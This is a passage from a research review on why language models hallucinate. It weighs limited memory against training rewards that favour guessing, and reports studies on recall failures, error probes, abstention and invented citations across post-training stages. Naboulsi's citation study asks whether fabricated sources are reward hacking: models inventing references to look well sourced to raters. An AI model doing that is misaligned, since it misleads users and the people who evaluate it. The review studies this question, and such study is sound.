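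The pattern of errors depends on the loss function. Guo and Li use log loss, which is $-\ln \hat{x}$ for a fact with score $\hat{x}$ and $-\ln(1-\hat{x})$ for a false claim with that score. They prove that the only optimal pattern under this loss gives every fact the same high score, gives most false claims 0, and gives a share $q$ of the false claims exactly the same score as the facts. With $b$ bits per fact, this share is $q = 2^{-b}$.

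Suppose a system stores an 8-bit fingerprint of each fact and accepts any claim whose fingerprint matches. It accepts every fact, but also about 1 in 256 false claims. Each person's birthday has 364 false alternatives, so on average between one and two of them would look as credible as the true date. A confidence threshold doesn't help, because one that rejects these false dates also rejects every fact. This example only illustrates the theorem, since the theorem treats claims as unrelated and birthdays are not rare enough for it to hold exactly.

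Log loss is partly responsible for this result. It penalises a score of 0 on a true fact without limit, so the model cannot afford to forget anything. If the model only has to accept or reject each claim, it can trade forgetting against false acceptance. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, express the trade-off as

$$\beta \;\geq\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{R + h(\alpha)}{\alpha}\right)$$

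where $\alpha$ is the share of facts that the model accepts, $\beta$ the share of false claims that it accepts, $R$ the information per fact and $h$ the entropy function, both in natural units (8 bits are 5.55). With 8 bits per fact and every fact accepted, $\beta$ is at least 1 in 256. If the model may reject one fact in ten, the minimum drops to about 1 in 680. It reaches zero only if the model rejects everything or has unlimited memory.

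Guo and Li tested the predicted pattern on very small transformers, which they trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some false strings did score as high as the true ones. In the model with one parameter per fact, the difference between the scores on facts and false strings was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the same losses, and the model stored close to Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter. They then used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 book numbers (ISBNs) or random 13-digit numbers. In those runs, the difference was 14% to 22% above the minimum, but the model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter.

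Guo and Li also varied the relative weight of the two kinds of mistake. When mistakes about facts counted for more, the small transformers recognised more facts but also accepted many more false strings. Guo and Li therefore advise developers to put more weight on rejecting falsehoods. So the number of hallucinations depends partly on the training objective, even in a theory built on limited memory.

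The experiments show that too little memory can cause confident false judgements, but they don't measure how many of a chatbot's errors it causes. The models in the experiments scored random strings, whereas a chatbot writes answers, and much of what it learns follows rules. Xu and colleagues extend the theory to a world that contains both rules and arbitrary facts. A model that uses memory to learn the rules has less left for the arbitrary facts, so it can generalise well and still classify false statements about those facts as true. In their experiments, adding facts that follow from rules did not necessarily help a model distinguish arbitrary facts from falsehoods, although larger models did better.

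### Stored facts that the model cannot recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested whether models lack facts or have them but fail to recall them. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most training data probably includes, and had a language model write ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

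To test whether a model encodes this fact, they gave it the article's text up to where Paterson's name appears. In one version the model continued the sentence, and in another it answered a question about the missing name. The fact counted as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers in either version were right. The model had to answer without reasoning first, because it might otherwise have worked out the name from other facts.

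To test recall, they took the article away and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist given the band, and two *reverse* questions asked for the band given the bassist. A model passed only if it gave mostly right answers to all four. Calderon and colleagues ran this test with and without *thinking*, the text that a model generates before its final answer. The results put each fact into one of five knowledge profiles:

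- *Direct recall*: the model encodes the fact and passes without thinking.
- *Recall with thinking*: the model encodes the fact but passes only with thinking.
- *Recall failure*: the model encodes the fact but fails even with thinking.
- *Encoding failure*: the model does not encode the fact and fails either way.
- *Inference without encoding*: the model passes with thinking although the test found no encoding. It may have reasoned its way to the answer, or the test may have missed the fact.

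They tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google, with eight responses to each question. For eight of the models, the table shows each profile as a percentage of the facts.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
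| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts, but without thinking it failed to recall about a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. Thinking reduced that share to 12%. Recall failures outnumber encoding failures by nearly seven to one for Gemini-3-Pro, but encoding failures are still more common for the small Gemma models.

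Calderon and colleagues' figures for Gemma suggest that larger models encode more facts and recall a larger share of them, although the paper concludes that size improves encoding but not necessarily recall. The share of encoded facts that a model recalls directly rises from about 6% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. Recall failures also rise, from 13.0% to 31.6% of all facts, but a model has to encode a fact before it can fail to recall it, and the larger models encode more.

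Recall depends strongly on how familiar a fact is. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. The direction of the question matters too. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. Earlier work often explained this difference, known as the *reversal curse*, by saying that models learn a link in one direction only. However, when the right answer appeared among four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, which means the models could recognise links that they could not always produce.

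Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. In models specially trained for it, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they did not encode. If the models had mainly been working out answers from other knowledge, thinking should have helped more with the facts they had not encoded. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to work it out. In the Gemma models, which lack this training, thinking made the answers more varied and less reliable.

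The gap between encoding and recall comes partly from their definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in one of two versions of the test, but it counts as recalled only if the model succeeds on four questions. Of the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it recalled 65% by this standard, but it passed the direct questions for 82.9%. Someone who asks only direct questions would therefore meet fewer recall failures than the table suggests. The encoding test also supplies about 100 words of context, which could help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

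Models are also more likely to have encoded facts from Wikipedia, so the results provide little evidence about private birthdays or details that appear on one obscure page, which are much more likely to be missing from the model. The results do not show whether a model would have abstained if given the chance, because the instructions asked for short answers and the scoring excluded responses that did not attempt one.

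### Errors on questions that the model can answer

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, use a different method to separate errors models make despite having the relevant knowledge from errors they make without it. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two standard question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and collected six answers to each question. A model counted as having the knowledge if all six answers were right, and as lacking it if all six were wrong. On TriviaQA, the models got about 66% of the questions right every time and about 30% wrong every time. On Natural Questions, the figures were roughly 32% and 63%.

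They then put the questions that a model had always got right into new prompts. The models now got 4% to 6% of these questions wrong on TriviaQA and 7% to 14% wrong on Natural Questions. Even prompts that weren't misleading could cause errors. When asked for truthful and accurate responses, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

To check the classification, Simhi and colleagues used *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The vector points from the average activation on wrong answers to the average on right ones. It contains no answers to particular questions, so it should mostly help when the model already knows the answer. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors classified as made despite knowing the answer, and 5% to 7% of the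 other errors. The difference supports the classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

HACK seems to find far fewer recall problems than Calderon and colleagues do. With ordinary prompts, Llama-3.1-8B made errors on about 11% of the Natural Questions it could answer, or only about 3% of the whole set. It got 64% of the set wrong on all six attempts. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as knowledge. If Llama could complete a fact in its original Wikipedia context but never produce it in reply to a plain question, Calderon and colleagues would count the fact as encoded, while Simhi and colleagues would count it as missing. Failing all six attempts shows that the model cannot answer the question as asked, but its weights may still encode the fact.

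### Signals of error inside the model

A model can avoid a false statement if something distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones. One such signal is the probability it gives to the first word of an answer. Another is *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times. Simhi and colleagues found that models tend to be more certain of right answers than wrong ones on both measures, even among only the questions the model could answer.

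The separation of right from wrong answers by certainty is far from complete. Even with the certainty threshold that best divided equal numbers of right and wrong answers, between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge counted as certain, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. These confident errors were not just noise, since they recurred on the same questions under different prompts. On Natural Questions, with probability as the measure, the overlap between prompts for Mistral-7B was about 41%, compared with 14% for random selections of its errors.

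Instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to make this worse. In the original Mistral model, about a fifth of the wrong answers had a probability of 0.5 or higher. In the instruction-tuned version, about a fifth had a probability of 0.9 or higher. This fits the decline in GPT-4's calibration after reinforcement learning, but the Mistral comparison does not show which part of post-training was responsible.

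A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can detect more. Simhi and colleagues trained probes on errors from one kind of prompt, and the probes detected errors from other kinds almost as well, with a difference of less than five percentage points. They also compared ways of deciding when a model should abstain. Methods based on certainty did well on ordinary errors but much worse on confident ones, while probes did about equally well on both. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer did worst on confident errors. Training a probe on a larger share of confident errors improved its results on them, but many remained.

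A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about errors, but not that the model uses this information when it chooses between answering and abstaining. The main probe experiments also compared right answers with errors on questions that the model could answer, so they provide less evidence about facts that it never learned. Guo and Li's theorem suggests a further limit. A model with too little memory may give some false claims exactly the same score as facts, and no amount of training would enable a rule based only on that score to separate them.

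### What recall failures mean for the capacity explanation

In the simplest capacity explanation, a model gives false answers because it is too small or was trained on too little data. This still fits Gemma3-4B, which encoded fewer than half of the Wikipedia facts. It fits Gemini-3-Pro poorly, because even with thinking, most of its remaining failures on the same facts involved facts it had encoded but failed to recall. More data of the same kind would mostly repeat facts it has already encoded.

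It is also unclear whether rewards cause recall failures. These failures are more common for obscure facts and reversed questions, which suggests that they depend on how often and in what order the training text presented a fact. Binary grading does not explain this pattern, because it gives a correct answer the same point however obscure the fact is and whichever way the question is asked.

Post-training could still play a part. Calderon and colleagues cite evidence that it can teach a model to use its stored knowledge better. They also cite a suggestion that new facts introduced at this stage can interfere with older ones. If a reward for correct answers improved recall, that would not show that earlier rewards had caused the failure, because the new reward might have trained the model to recall facts that pretraining had left hard to retrieve.

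A recall failure also explains only part of a hallucination. It explains why the model doesn't name Bobby Paterson, but not why it names someone else. A model that cannot recall the bassist could still reply "I don't know" if it can detect the failure and its training has not made guessing more likely.

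## What a change of reward can show about a cause

The most direct test of the reward explanation is to change only the reward. An experimenter trains two copies of one model with the same questions, prompts, number of updates and KL penalty. The first copy trains under binary grading, and the second also loses a point for each wrong answer. If the second copy states fewer falsehoods on new questions, the experimenter attributes the difference to the reward.

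Comparing models from different stages of training is no substitute for changing the reward. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared twelve open models from successive stages and found that asking for sources made the post-trained ones invent many more citations. Rewarding answers that look well sourced could explain this result, but so could teaching models to follow instructions, since a model trained to do so would produce citations on request whether or not it knew any. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward responsible would require changing it during training, which the study did not do.

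### Creating, preserving and suppressing errors

Even that experiment doesn't settle whether the old reward caused the hallucinations, because "caused" can mean two things. The old reward may have *created* the errors, so that a model that used to abstain or answer correctly now states falsehoods. Or it may have *preserved* errors that arose earlier, for instance in pretraining. A new reward might *suppress* errors wherever they came from, so its success doesn't show that the old reward created or preserved them.

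Suppose a model gives a wrong birthday, 3 July, after training with binary grading, then says "I don't know" after further training with a penalty for wrong answers. The penalty has suppressed the error, but showing that binary grading created it requires asking the model the same question before any of this training. If the model said "I don't know" then, binary grading is a plausible cause. If it already said "3 July", the error existed before binary grading. Binary grading could still have preserved the error, but only if the error would have disappeared without that reward. Testing this requires training another copy of the model in the same way, but with a reward that doesn't depend on whether the model answers or abstains.

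If a new reward reduces errors, then the old reward preserved them in a weak sense, because developers could have used the new one from the start. A lack of aspirin preserves a headache in the same sense. The reward explanation is the stronger claim that binary grading discourages abstention.

With GRPO, the reward directly pushes a model towards guessing on a question only when at least one reply in the group is correct, because a group in which every reply scores 0 produces no update. On questions the model never gets right, any push towards guessing has to carry over from questions it sometimes gets right.

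Doctors face a similar problem when they infer the cause of a disease from a treatment that works. *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?* argues that whether antidepressants work is a separate question from whether low serotonin causes depression. Researchers have also tested the supposed cause by depleting serotonin to see whether depression followed, but according to *Serotonin and Depression* they got no consistent results.

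The equivalent test for language models is to take a model that abstains when it should, train it with binary grading, and see whether it starts to guess. If it did, that would show that binary grading can cause falsehoods, but not that it caused those in any particular released model.

### An example in which both causes are necessary

The reward and capacity explanations can both be true of the same error, as an idealised calculation shows. A model has to learn a long list of facts, each with 16 equally likely answers, and has one bit of memory per fact. Only the answers use this memory, and storing each one exactly takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits.

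If the model has to answer every question, the rate-distortion formula that Wang and colleagues use gives its lowest possible error rate $D$:

$$4 - h(D) - D\log_2 15 = 1$$

Here $h$ is the binary entropy function. The solution is $D \approx 0.512$, so even the best code is wrong on about 51% of the facts. With 1,000 facts, the memory has 1,000 bits, enough to pick out one of $2^{1000}$ ready-made lists of answers. If these lists are well spread out, one of them agrees with the truth on nearly half of the facts, and the model stores the number of that list. (The match approaches 49% as the number of facts grows.)

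If the model may abstain, it can avoid all errors by storing a quarter of the facts exactly and answering "I don't know" to the rest. *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime* (2012) gives the general formula for a decoder that may leave blanks, $R(d) = H(S) - d$, where $H(S)$ is the information in one answer, 4 bits, and $d$ is the average information lost to blanks. With $R = 1$ bit of memory per fact, the loss is 3 bits per fact, or three blanks for every four facts.

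The table scores these strategies under binary grading and at the threshold $t = 0.75$, where a wrong answer costs 3 points.

| Strategy with 1 bit per fact | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Binary grading | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best code for answering everything | 48.8% | 51.2% | 0% | 0.49 | −1.05 |
| Store a quarter, guess the rest | 29.7% | 70.3% | 0% | 0.30 | −1.81 |
| Store a quarter, abstain on the rest | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

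Under binary grading, the code that is wrong half the time scores almost twice as high as the strategy that never errs. The penalty reverses the order. A developer can eliminate every error without adding memory by changing the reward and letting the model store the facts accordingly, or can keep binary grading and eliminate every error by raising the memory to 4 bits per fact.

Removing either cause eliminates all of the errors, so by this test each is responsible for all of them. The errors can't be divided into a share due to the reward and a share due to capacity here, because they occur only when memory is short and the reward also favours guessing. The two remedies do differ for the user, since more memory makes all the answers correct, while the new reward leaves three questions in four unanswered.

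The timing of the reward change also matters. Once the model has stored the facts with the code for answering everything, each of its answers has the same 49% chance of being right, and nothing distinguishes the right ones. If the penalty is introduced only then, the best the model can do is abstain on every question and score 0. To reach 0.25, it would have to see the facts again and store them differently.

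A model with room for only a quarter of the information in a set of 4-bit facts could store a quarter of the facts exactly, or one bit about every fact. The pretraining loss is the same either way, because both leave an average of 3 bits of uncertainty per fact. An experimenter who changes the reward only in post-training might therefore find that the model cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and blame capacity. The same reward, applied while the model was storing the facts, could have produced a model that never errs because it stores a quarter of them exactly and abstains on the rest.

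The main objection to this example is that knowing which facts are stored may also take memory. Wang and colleagues call the assumption that it takes none *free addressing*. They estimate that recording which $M$ of $N$ questions the memory covers takes about $\log_2 \binom{N}{M}$ bits. For an arbitrary 250 out of 1,000 facts, that is about 806 of the 1,000 bits available. If the model has to fit both the record and the answers into those 1,000 bits, it can store only about 119 facts. It still makes no errors, and under the penalty it still outscores the code that answers everything, but its score falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

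A fixed rule, such as storing the first 250 facts on the list, avoids this extra storage. Real models have no such list, and they get questions about people their training text never mentioned. When questions without a stored answer vastly outnumber the others, the theorem by Guo and Li implies that a model needs 4 bits per fact, as many as the answer itself takes, to limit the share of unanswerable questions it mistakes for answerable ones to 1 in 16.

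Guo and Li add that every threshold involves a trade-off between rejecting facts and accepting falsehoods, whether it is applied to a probability or to the output of a long chain of checks. On this view, a reward that only makes a model more cautious will also make it give fewer correct answers. The model could avoid this loss only if training also led it to devote more memory to these facts, which Guo and Li consider possible because the memory budget depends on the training process.

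### Better answers or better-chosen abstentions

If a new reward lowers the number of wrong answers, the next step is to find out how. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* derives a formula for this by comparing the model's response to each question before and after training.

A wrong answer can disappear because the trained model corrects it or because it abstains. The trained model may also break an answer that used to be right. The number of wrong answers afterwards is therefore the number before, minus the corrected ones, plus the broken ones, minus the wrong ones that the model now withholds. Dividing by the number of questions it still answers gives the risk at coverage $c$:

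$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the share of answers that were wrong before training, when the model answered every question. *Answering ability*, $G_{\text{ans}}$, is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions the trained model answers. *Distinguishing ability*, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of the trained model's abstentions that are on questions it got wrong before training.

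Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After training, it answers 70 and abstains on 30, so $c = 0.7$ and the formula becomes $r = 0.571 - G_{\text{ans}} - 0.429\,G_{\text{dis}}$. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| What training changed | Wrong answers withheld | Net corrections | $G_{\text{ans}}$ | $G_{\text{dis}}$ | Wrong answers left | Risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
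| The model abstains at random | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 28 | 40% | 28% |
| It abstains mostly where it was wrong | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 16 | 23% | 16% |
| It abstains at random but answers better | 12 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 16 | 23% | 16% |

Random abstention lowers only the hallucination rate, as in the earlier example of withholding every fifth answer. The other two models have the same coverage and risk, and the same 54 correct answers, so they would get equal scores on any measure based on those totals. But only the model that abstains mostly on questions it had answered wrongly has shown any self-knowledge.

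The formula compares two methods fairly only if both answer the same share of questions. *Strong yet Controllable* gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%), and the second has the higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

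The solution is to compare the original model and the trained model at *matched coverage*. The experimenter attaches a measure of confidence to the original model's answers and withholds the least confident ones until it answers the same share of questions as the trained model. The answers themselves don't change, so $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 0 by construction and any reduction in risk comes from choosing better which answers to withhold. If the original model with a threshold distinguishes its errors as well as the trained model does, then the information about errors was available before the reward changed. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* found this result on average with its strongest measure of confidence.

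The decomposition has two limits as evidence about causes. First, it classifies an abstention by what the model answered before training. If the model was wrong then, learned the right answer during training and abstains anyway, the abstention still counts as good. Second, the decomposition describes what changed but doesn't identify which part of the reward changed it. A scheme that gives +1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers can improve the answers just by rewarding correct ones, as binary grading also does. Separating that effect from the effect of scoring abstentions above wrong answers requires a copy of the model trained on the same questions for accuracy alone.

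### Other things that change along with the reward

Coverage is the most common confound, and it can affect comparisons in either direction. In Naboulsi's citation study, OLMo-2 cited something in 5% of its responses before post-training and in 76% afterwards. A model that cites nothing cannot invent a citation, so its low fabrication rate is poor evidence of honesty.

Length has a similar effect on longer texts. If a biography shrinks from ten claims with two falsehoods to five claims with one, the number of falsehoods halves but the share of claims that are false stays the same. A control that changes only the length can help separate these effects. Naboulsi asked post-trained models the same questions with a plain prompt, with a request for a thorough answer that did not mention sources, and with a request for at least two citations. An estimated 34%, 45% and 74% of responses, respectively,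 contained a fabricated citation. The request for a thorough answer accounts for about 11 of the 40 points by which fabrication rose, and the remaining 28 or so depend on the request for citations.

Training labels can give a model new knowledge. R-Tuning teaches a model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers. In the version that *Strong yet Controllable* tested, the training texts contained the reference answer to every question, including those the model had got wrong. If the model later gives more correct answers, it may have learned them from these texts. In reinforcement learning the model receives only scores, but rewarding a lucky guess also teaches it that answer. Experimenters therefore need test questions about facts that do not appear in the training questions.

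A model can also learn the answer format. Suppose 10 of the 40 wrong answers in the earlier example were correct but marked wrong because the grader could not read their format. Training could fix all ten without making the model any more truthful, and the decomposition would count them as corrections. *Strong yet Controllable* observed that format violations and endless repetition came mostly from models that had not gone through reinforcement learning. It scored only the questions on which every method gave a usable output. This prevents the trained models from getting credit for better formatting, but it also limits the results to those questions. The paper used one language model as the grader in training and a different one for the final test, so that a model could not score well merely by learning the first grader's weaknesses.

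Finally, training may not produce the behavior that the reward favors. If an experiment finds no effect, the reward may be irrelevant, or the model may never have sampled an abstention for training to reinforce. An effect can also be misleading, because a new reward can change how much the model learns as well as what it learns. A GRPO group of wrong answers and abstentions produces an update only if the two earn different rewards, so the copy trained with the penalty learns from more of its questions.

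An experiment in *Strong yet Controllable* shows how far trained models can depart from the behavior that would maximize their reward. It trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changing only the reward for abstaining, which was −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 or 0. A correct answer always earned +1 and a wrong one −1. At −1, abstaining is no better than being wrong. At −0.9, a model should abstain only if its answer has less than a 5% chance of being right, and at 0 only if the chance is below 50%. Models should therefore abstain more as the reward rises. The trained models answered nearly everything at −1 and abstained far more at −0.9, but changed little or irregularly at the higher rewards.

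A model that was nearly always either certain or clueless would behave somewhat like this, but that would not explain the irregular changes. The reward clearly had an effect, since nothing else differed, but the size of the effect had little to do with the incentive. An experimenter who tested only −1 and 0 therefore could not conclude that the models had learned to abstain below 50%.

### What each explanation predicts

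Naboulsi also tried to separate the explanations without changing the reward, by comparing questions about real but rarely cited sources with questions about sources that do not exist. A model probably can't answer either kind. Naboulsi argues that models should behave similarly on both if they fabricate because they cannot retrieve a source, but differently if they fabricate because training rewards it, since an honest reply would be different in each case. Naboulsi predicted that, with post-training, fabrication would rise most steeply for the rarely cited sources, but it did not.

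This result is only weak evidence against the reward explanation. A model that cannot tell an obscure source from a non-existent one would treat both the same way, whatever its training had rewarded. The test therefore assumes that the model has some of the self-knowledge in dispute.

Changing the reward gives clearer predictions. Those in the table are for experiments that match coverage, control for the confounds above, and use new test questions. The capacity explanation covers several limits, which do not always lead to the same prediction.

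| Outcome | Reward explanation | Capacity explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising errors turns wrong answers into abstentions, and right answers stay | Predicts it | Fits missing or unrecalled facts; counts against poor self-knowledge |
| Penalising errors leads to more abstentions, but they are no better than random ones | Does not predict it, unless training failed | Poor self-knowledge predicts it |
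| Penalising errors turns wrong answers into right ones | Predicts it only if the old reward had impaired recall | Fits a recall limit that training can ease; counts against missing facts |
| Penalising errors changes nothing | Counts against it, unless training failed | Fits poor self-knowledge |
| Binary grading makes a model that used to abstain start guessing | Predicts it | Does not predict the change, but explains why the guesses are wrong |
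| With the reward unchanged, more memory or more facts turn wrong answers into right ones | Does not predict it, but can accommodate it | Predicts it |

Some of these outcomes fit both explanations, so an experiment that varied both causes could reveal more. Wang and colleagues already vary the size of a model's adapter and the number of facts it has to learn. Because the facts are made up, they know exactly which ones each model has seen. Training each of those models under both rewards would show whether falsehoods depend mainly on memory, mainly on the reward, or, as in the example with 16 answers, on both together.

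## Hallucination before and after ordinary post-training

If post-training rewards guessing, models should hallucinate more after it than before. Some researchers have tested this by comparing the checkpoints (copies of a model's weights) that some developers publish from each stage of training, and others have run the training themselves. They have mostly found that some part of post-training makes models invent more or abstain less, but they disagree about which part, and the part they identify does not always involve a reward.

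### Invented citations at each stage

Naboulsi studied invented citations, where the reward explanation looks especially plausible. An answer with sources looks well supported, and a rater who doesn't look the sources up cannot tell a real one from a fake. A model that earned high ratings by inventing sources would be *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a proxy, here the appearance of being sourced, while doing worse on what the proxy is meant to measure.

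Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, statistical models and exclusion rules publicly before querying any model. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine, with 100 questions of each kind in each subject:

- *Known-real* questions ask for works that exist and that many others cite.
- *Obscure-but-real* questions ask for works that exist but have only 2 to 49 citations.
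- *Unanswerable* questions ask for works that do not exist. Naboulsi searched several databases for near matches to make sure.

The twelve checkpoints come from Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo-2 with 13 billion. Each model has four checkpoints: a base version (pretraining only), one after supervised fine-tuning, one after DPO, and a final release, which in the Tülu models adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone, and the other three added either a request for at least two academic citations, a request for a thorough answer, or an invitation to admit uncertainty about whether a source exists.

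That produced 43,200 responses. A program looked up each citation in databases, and a language model with web search judged those the databases did not confirm. A response counted as fabricated if at least one citation was fake, and as clean if it cited nothing. The table gives percentages across all questions and prompts. The third row for each model is about the second divided by the first.

| Model | Responses | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
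|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | That cite something | 21 | 62 | 80 | 80 |
| | With a fabricated citation | 9 | 36 | 51 | 53 |
| | Fabricated, among those that cite | 44 | 57 | 63 | 65 |
| Tülu 3 70B | That cite something | 19 | 67 | 84 | 84 |
| | With a fabricated citation | 9 | 29 | 41 | 41 |
| | Fabricated, among those that cite | 48 | 42 | 48 | 48 |
| OLMo-2 13B | That cite something | 5 | 55 | 76 | 76 |
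| | With a fabricated citation | 3 | 34 | 49 | 49 |
| | Fabricated, among those that cite | 62 | 62 | 64 | 63 |

Fabrication rises steeply in all three models. The study's headline figure, a rise from 4.8% to 56.7%, is the statistical model's estimate for the obscure-but-real questions only, although the abstract presents it as an overall rise.

Most of the rise in fabricated citations happens during supervised fine-tuning, where nobody scores the model's guesses. Compared with the base models, the odds of a fabricated citation were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after DPO. The odds were the same in the final releases as after DPO, so reinforcement learning with checkable rewards added no measurable increase. The increase during DPO could reflect a preference for answers with sources. The larger increase during supervised fine-tuning needs another explanation,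 and the simplest is that the models were imitating replies that contain citations.

The rows for responses that cite something suggest that post-training mainly changed how often the models cite. In Tülu 3 70B and OLMo-2, a response with citations was about as likely to contain a fake one before post-training as after it. Only Tülu 3 8B got clearly worse by this measure, and part of the increase may be because its citing responses went from about 1.2 citations each to 1.8, which gives each response more chances to include a fake. The base models already invented works when they cited any, so post-training seems mostly to have made an existing fault appear much more often.

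### Asking for sources

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. Adding a request for two citations to the bare question raised the estimated share of post-trained checkpoints' responses that contained a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7% (39.5 points). In the base models, the same request lowered the rate from 9.0% to 0.8% (8.3 points). The difference between these two changes is the 47.8-point interaction that Naboulsi puts first among the findings. It was large in all three subjects (42.5 points in law, 48.5 in science, 48.9 in medicine).

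The base models mostly responded to the request for citations by citing nothing, so the fall in their rates is not a sign of honesty. The fall also did not hold up when Naboulsi added three more checkpoints. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations, much like a post-trained model, and Naboulsi does not know why. With all fifteen checkpoints, the interaction shrinks to 41.5 points, while the rise in the post-trained models stays at about 40.

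The request for a thorough answer, which controls for length, accounts for only about 11 of the 40 points. The remaining difference between the two requests is 28.4 points with a correction to the data and 12.6 without it. Naboulsi made the correction because the databases had wrongly confirmed 8 citations in a hand-checked sample of 20. He had the language model re-examine 6,852 citations that the databases had accepted. Both differences exceed the 5-point threshold that Naboulsi set in advance, when a pilot on a commercial model suggested a difference in the opposite direction.

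The control rules out length as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out the rival explanation from the previous section, that post-trained models supply citations on request simply because they have learned to follow instructions.

By contrast, inviting the models to admit uncertainty reduced fabrication. Across all the checkpoints, it fell from 55% to 14% on unanswerable questions, from 29% to 8% on obscure-but-real ones, and from 16% to 11% on known-real ones. If the models had a fixed inability to recognise missing sources, one added sentence would not be expected to have such a large effect. Some of the drop is due to general caution, though, because the models also cited less than half as often.

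Some evidence also suggests that the activations of one of the models, Tülu 3 8B, contain a usable signal of whether a citation is real. Naboulsi trained a probe on these activations and tested it on citations from other questions. Given one fabricated and one real citation, the probe ranked them correctly 89% of the time. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations. As with the probes of Simhi and colleagues, this result does not show that the model uses the signal when it writes.

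### The prediction about obscure works

Naboulsi included questions about obscure but real works to separate incentive from capability, because a model probably can't retrieve either an obscure work or an imaginary one, but honest responses to the two would differ. Naboulsi predicted that if training rewards fabrication, fabrication should rise most steeply over post-training for the obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest.

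From one stage to the next, the odds of fabrication rose 9% more for obscure-but-real questions than for known-real ones, but the 95% interval, from 2% less to 21% more, is compatible with no difference. With fifteen checkpoints, the estimate changed to 7% less. The odds rose even more slowly for unanswerable questions, possibly because the models already fabricated so often on them that there was less room for an increase.

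The first of these null results is weak evidence against the effect. Naboulsi planned for 23 checkpoints but ran 12, which left a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the registered size, or 54% at the strictest threshold the analysis might require. The 15-checkpoint version raises those chances to 83% and 69%. Its null result is therefore stronger evidence, especially because the estimate is in the opposite direction.

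But even a well-powered null result would not refute the reward explanation, because the explanation does not clearly imply the prediction. The test assumes that a model can tell an obscure work from an imaginary one, as the previous section noted, and that the reward makes faking more attractive for obscure works. A rater who likes citations and never checks them would give a fake the same credit whatever the question, so faking would rise across all three kinds of question, which is roughly what happened.

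Naboulsi's last experiment illustrates such a crude reward with a simple preference model that used only surface features of each response, such as the number and format of citations. The model was trained on 14,400 Tülu 3 responses, half of them from post-trained checkpoints. In pairs of OLMo-2 responses, it preferred the one from the post-trained model 86% of the time. This fell to 52% when both responses had the same number of citations, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. A reward that counted citations would thus favour the models that fabricate more. The experiment cannot show whether the actual training of these models included anything like such a reward.

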